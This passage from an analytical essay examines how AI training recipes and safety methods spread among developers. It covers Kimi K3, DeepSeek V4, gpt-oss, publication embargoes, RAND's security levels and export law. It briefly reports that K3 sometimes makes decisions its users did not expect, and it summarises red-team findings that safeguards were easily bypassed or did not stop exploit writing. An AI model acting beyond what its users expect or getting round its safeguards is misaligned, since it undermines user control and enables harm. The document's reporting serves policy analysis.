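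Moonshot's launch post for K3 discusses benchmarks at length but barely mentions risks or ways to reduce them, according to *On Kimi K3*. Moonshot did disclose one safety-relevant flaw, excessive proactiveness, meaning K3 sometimes makes decisions on its own that the user did not expect. The technical report adds tests of hacking ability. Moonshot did not submit the model for the White House's voluntary pre-release review, and early users reported seeing no safeguards for biology.

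Outside testers have looked mainly at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking networks during their tests. On their benchmark of Chrome flaws, K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one by the end of 2025. But K3 failed every task in the hardest set, which involves finding new flaws in real software.

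The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safeguards kept examples of hacking out of K3's training data. If so, the safeguards limited what an imitator could learn as well as what users could do. They don't limit a developer with a published recipe in the same way, because it can set up its own hacking tasks and train on them with RL.

The table of contents of DeepSeek's V4 report lists no section on safety. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as maths, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, then merged them by distillation. Moonshot did much the same for K3. Either company could have added a specialist in handling dangerous requests, but neither lists one among its examples. DeepSeek did train V4-Pro to refuse harmful requests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that it refused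 every openly harmful request, but that people with little skill could bypass its safeguards almost every time, even with a trick already known from an earlier DeepSeek model. Unlike a company that runs a closed model, DeepSeek can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both security and performance. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro, a later DeepSeek model, measures only ability and cost. V4-Pro scored an estimated 32 percent on a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Weaker hacking ability makes the model less dangerous for now, but it is not evidence that the model's safeguards work.

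OpenAI took more precautions with gpt-oss, although it disclosed far less about how to build the model. In its model card, OpenAI says it filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. It also fine-tuned a copy of the larger gpt-oss model for misuse in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The copy stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Fine-tuning for misuse is a better test of an open-weight model than counting refusals, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

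OpenAI did not publish enough for others to copy its data filter. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers, including OpenAI, have mentioned filtering their data, but none has explained precisely what it removed, how, or how well the filter worked. Of the three developers compared here, OpenAI described the most safety work but shared the least know-how of any kind, while Moonshot and DeepSeek published detailed recipes with little about safety.

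### Whether safety know-how spreads as fast

Pan's code histories track RL methods in general, so they give no separate lag for safety methods. At least one safety method can be considered separately: the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025, about eight months before DeepSeek-V4 and eleven before K3. A developer has to filter its data before pretraining starts, just as it has to choose an architecture. Changes that must be made before pretraining have taken nine months or more to reach another developer's large model, so even a developer eager to use the method might have been too late for V4. If neither model used it, that would be only weak evidence that safety know-how spreads unusually slowly.

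Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a developer has filtered its data. K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgement in computational biology, according to *On Kimi K3*, but this doesn't show whether its data was filtered, because a good filter would leave most of that ability intact. Evaluators would have to test for the dangerous knowledge itself, and *On Kimi K3* raises the concern that nobody does this routinely for open-weight models.

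Developers have less commercial reason to adopt safety methods than methods like GSPO. A developer that adopts GSPO gets a better model for the same money, and its customers notice. Filtering out dangerous biology has a small cost and mostly benefits people who will never use the model. No shared framework included GRPO until the month R1 came out, and frameworks may take even longer to add a safety method if customers never ask for it.

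Governments could provide that demand, but they may not agree on the danger. Lambert reads China's renewed support for open models in July 2026 as a sign that its government does not see serious risks in current ones. He thinks the harm would have been fairly minor even if Anthropic had released the weights of Claude Mythos, though he expects this to change as models improve. He also thinks heavy restrictions on open-weight models would only slightly delay the same abilities and would make people feel they no longer had to prepare.

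## What delaying or withholding a report achieves

Developers who held back a report have typically kept its contents secret for months rather than years. Most of these secrets came out when the developer published the work or released a product, and the rest when a competitor published something equivalent. Nobody has measured how much this delayed other developers' models, so the evidence consists of a few cases and some estimates of what would have happened if the reports had not been held back.

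### How long past secrets lasted

In the 2022 case studies, Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before the paper came out and could have published it four months sooner. DeepMind published its Gopher paper 12 months after training ended, and Cottier thinks it could have published it nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to understand the possible harms first. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier suspects that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

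Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed diffusion significantly. The argument is stronger for GPT-3, because no other developer announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver, a year after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind was still withholding Gopher then. By the time the Gopher paper appeared, several companies had shown they could train models of that size, so the delay could have kept only the details secret.

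OpenAI kept its work on reasoning secret for at least ten months, from November 2023 or earlier until it released o1-preview in September 2024. The release showed that the approach worked, but OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position. DeepSeek published its R1 report four months later, and competitors then had little need for OpenAI's training method.

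The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The company had also toughened its internal review, making it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that exposed weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Outsiders don't know which papers it delayed or whether competitors reached the same results in the meantime.

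DeepSeek's R1 report is a smaller case of the same kind, because DeepSeek published the method but left out settings that mattered.

| What the developer held back | How long the secret lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 7 months after training | OpenAI published the paper |
| Gopher | 12 months after training | DeepMind published the paper |
| OpenAI's success with reasoning | At least 10 months | OpenAI released o1-preview |
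| A method for training such a model | 4 more months | DeepSeek published its own |
| Some Google DeepMind papers | 6 months each, by rule | The embargo expires |
| R1's clipping limit | 8 weeks until others had a workaround, 12 months until the real figure | The DAPO paper, then DeepSeek's revised report |

The table can't include secrets that nobody outside has discovered. Those may have lasted longest, so secrecy may work better than these cases suggest.

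### What one developer's silence buys

Withholding a method delays other developers only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Suppose $k$ other developers could find the method and would publish it, and each would need $m$ months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first of them would then publish after $m/k$ months on average. If the original developer holds back its report for $D$ months, it delays publication by an average of

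$$\frac{m}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kD/m}\right).$$

With $m = 24$ and six such developers, a six-month embargo delays the spread of the know-how by about 3.1 months, and never publishing delays it by only four. With a single other developer, the delays are 5.3 and 24 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an embargo loses much of its effect when many capable competitors publish.

The formula also assumes that developers make discoveries independently. But they read the same papers and run into the same problems, so several may find a solution at about the same time. DeepSeek and Moonshot both published reports on large-scale RL in January 2025, so withholding either report would not have kept the approach secret for long. GPT-3 was different because few companies were trying anything similar. If another developer would have needed about six months to build a similar model without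 OpenAI's papers, as Cottier estimates, OpenAI's avoidable four-month delay could have had most of its intended effect.

Delaying or withholding a report achieves more when few others can make the discovery or when nobody can see the method in the product. For example, the problem that led to QK-Clip appeared only in a large test run, which few developers could do. A developer that releases weights can still hide its optimiser, RL methods and data.

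Competitors can also agree to withhold their work. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the weights of the largest version until November. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had trained a similar model and followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it didn't think the risks justified the delay. Two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy in August.

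Physicists had the same problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep results on nuclear fission secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and other physicists in the United States then published too. Secrecy took hold in the United States only in 1940, after scientists there persuaded journals to hold back fission papers.

A short delay can also have very uneven effects. A developer might begin a new 90-day training run as soon as the last one ends, and need 55 days to read about a new architecture and test it. If a competitor publishes 30 days late, the developer misses a starting date about one time in three and has to wait another 90 days. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its average loss is 30 days, the same as the delay.

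### What it takes to keep a method secret

A developer that decides not to publish a method still has to stop it from getting out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what that would require. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance its efficiency or performance. The definition covers pretraining, post-training and running finished models, but excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

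Model weights are easier to protect than training insights because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. An insight may exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of the many employees who need it to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable insights are also the easiest to pass on. The attention mechanism behind the transformer changed the field, yet a researcher could explain it in a casual conversation. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to pass on, but it isn't necessarily more valuable.

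Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. They cite the idea of a reasoning model as one that outsiders easily notice and reproduce, which fits what happened after o1. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

The team consulted 20 experts, who rated threats and protections on worksheets. Ten met for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts at greater length. Nearly all were security specialists, with only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so they were better placed to judge threats than to judge how much the protections would slow research.

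From these judgements and a review of the literature, the team defined five security levels, each of which builds on the one below:

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices for research |
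| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Shielded rooms, limits on travel, review of what staff publish |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work |

Many developers probably meet the first two levels already, and defence contractors work under conditions like the third. The fourth and fifth would change how a research organisation works. At level 4, employees could work remotely only from approved places and would have to report certain relationships. At level 5, they might live on site, and nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects. Companies might need government help and years of preparation.

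The study illustrates level 5 with a researcher who needs a result from another project. She can't ask the people who have it because she doesn't know who they are. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers on the other project write a summary without the sensitive details, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it to a handover point. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, so a company that worked this way could easily miss a useful combination.

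The experts largely agreed that the upper levels would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it, and the answer depends partly on how long a secret would otherwise last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continues and a leader keeps all its new methods to itself for $D$ months, its advantage in efficiency is

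$$2^{D/8}.$$

A six-month lead is equivalent to having about 70 percent more processors, and a single report accounts for only a small part of that. The advantage also stays the same size, while delays from security restrictions accumulate. If the restrictions made research 20 percent slower, the company would lose 2.4 months of progress each year, and a competitor that hadn't slowed down would erase the six-month lead in two and a half years. The 20 percent is an assumption, since the study doesn't estimate the slowdown.

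### Why developers publish

Withholding reports may make it harder to recruit researchers. Cottier argues that researchers gain prestige when others can check and reproduce their work, so they prefer employers that let them publish. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions.

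According to Nolan, 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Neither company publishes its frontier recipes, which is a reason to doubt that publication rules drove these departures. Current and former staff also mentioned higher pay, shares in companies about to go public and frustration with Google's position in AI. Publication rules may matter most to researchers who joined for open-ended science. If a strict embargo leads those researchers to leave, it could spread some of the know-how it was meant to protect, because they take what they know to their next employer.

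Publication also makes results more credible, because other researchers can judge the method as well as the scores. A little-known company may gain more from that credibility than from a few months of secrecy.

Adoption is a third motive. Lambert thinks Chinese developers originally released their models to gain users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. Nvidia had a different commercial reason to publish its Megatron-LM code, which helps people train large models on Nvidia's chips. But most users need the weights and instructions for running them, not the training recipe. OpenAI released gpt-oss while disclosing very little about its training, so the wish for adoption doesn't explain why Moonshot wrote a 47-page report.

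Chinese government policy now favours openness, at least in general terms. President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he said that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Lambert reads this as a direct commitment to open-source AI, but it is a single sentence, and Xi did not mention weights or technical reports. He also called for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control.

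Specialists on Chinese policy expect pressure on Beijing both to keep AI models open and to restrict them. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that Beijing is not ready to give up open source, because popular Chinese models could make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But frontier models are expensive to train, which makes it more tempting to sell closed ones, and releasing models becomes riskier as they become more capable. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to media reports that China may restrict access to its open models. She finds it unclear whether officials worry more about safety or about losing know-how.

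Companies' decisions about openness have also been mixed. Alibaba usually kept its largest models closed, but in July 2026 it announced it would release the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Moonshot described K3 in detail but tightened its licence.

In 2022, Cottier was 70 percent confident that the three leading language-model developers would become more closed each year. He gave the same odds that, for at least five years, some developer would stay within a year of the frontier and want to spread frontier abilities. Both predictions look correct four years later. The leaders disclose less than they did when OpenAI published GPT-3's settings, and several Chinese companies publish much more while staying within months of them.

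### How the law treats a published recipe

Neither European nor American law gives developers much reason to keep a recipe secret, but neither requires them to publish one.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to keep technical documentation covering training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, data, and compute. This documentation is close to a technical report, but developers only have to give it to regulators on request, and the regulators must protect trade secrets. Developers also have to give some information to companies that build on the model. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

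Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and how to use it. The developer doesn't have to explain how it trained the model, so even one that disclosed as little about training as OpenAI did for gpt-oss could qualify. It must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

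It also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. By the $6ND$ rule of thumb, DeepSeek's pretraining of V4-Pro falls just below the line, at about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, but post-training counts towards the total as well. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the line at

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}} \approx 16 \text{ trillion tokens},$$

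slightly more than the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used for K2. K3 may fail to qualify in any case because of its licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open if some users need a separate commercial agreement, as large companies that sell access to K3 do. The largest open-weight models, whose recipes are the most useful to competitors, are therefore the least likely to benefit from the exemption.

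The US Export Administration Regulations don't apply to unclassified technology once a developer has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example on an open website. There are narrow exceptions, such as some encryption software. An American company can therefore post a training recipe for anyone in the world to read, but it would generally need a licence to send the same unpublished recipe to a Chinese company on the US government's restricted list. The January 2025 rule on exports of advanced model weights also exempted published weights, though the Commerce Department said four months later that it would rescind the rule.

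### Delays, vetted readers and missing details

Delaying a report keeps the scientific record complete and gives others time to prepare. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and Gopher are the best evidence that delays slow diffusion, but they are one researcher's judgements. DeepMind's embargo could provide better evidence if the company disclosed when it finished each paper. Researchers could then check how often someone else published the same idea first.

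A developer can also publish on time but quietly. OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of the peak they reached in late July. The quiet release may have delayed publicity, but specialists at other labs could read the paper from the first day.

The only evidence on **sharing with vetted researchers** comes from releases of model weights. Meta at first gave OPT-175B to researchers who applied and had a relevant publication. It used a similar process for LLaMA, a later model, in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. A training recipe would probably be harder to contain, because it is much smaller than a set of weights and easier to repeat from memory. Vetted readers could still check a developer's safety claims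 before the public saw the details. But an American developer that did this would lose the exclusion of published information from export controls, because its readers couldn't pass the recipe on freely.

**Leaving out selected details** has the most direct evidence behind it. The gaps in the R1 report held up the DAPO team for eight weeks at most. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3's training code suggest that such gaps hurt weak teams most, since EleutherAI would have gained far more from the code than Meta would have. That is a drawback if the aim is safety, because the companies and states best able to turn a recipe into a dangerous model would be delayed least. Omissions can also remove details that safety researchers need, such as how a developer filtered its data or what went wrong during RL. A developer could instead publish those details and withhold the settings that mainly make training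 cheaper, but nobody has tested how much delay that would cause.
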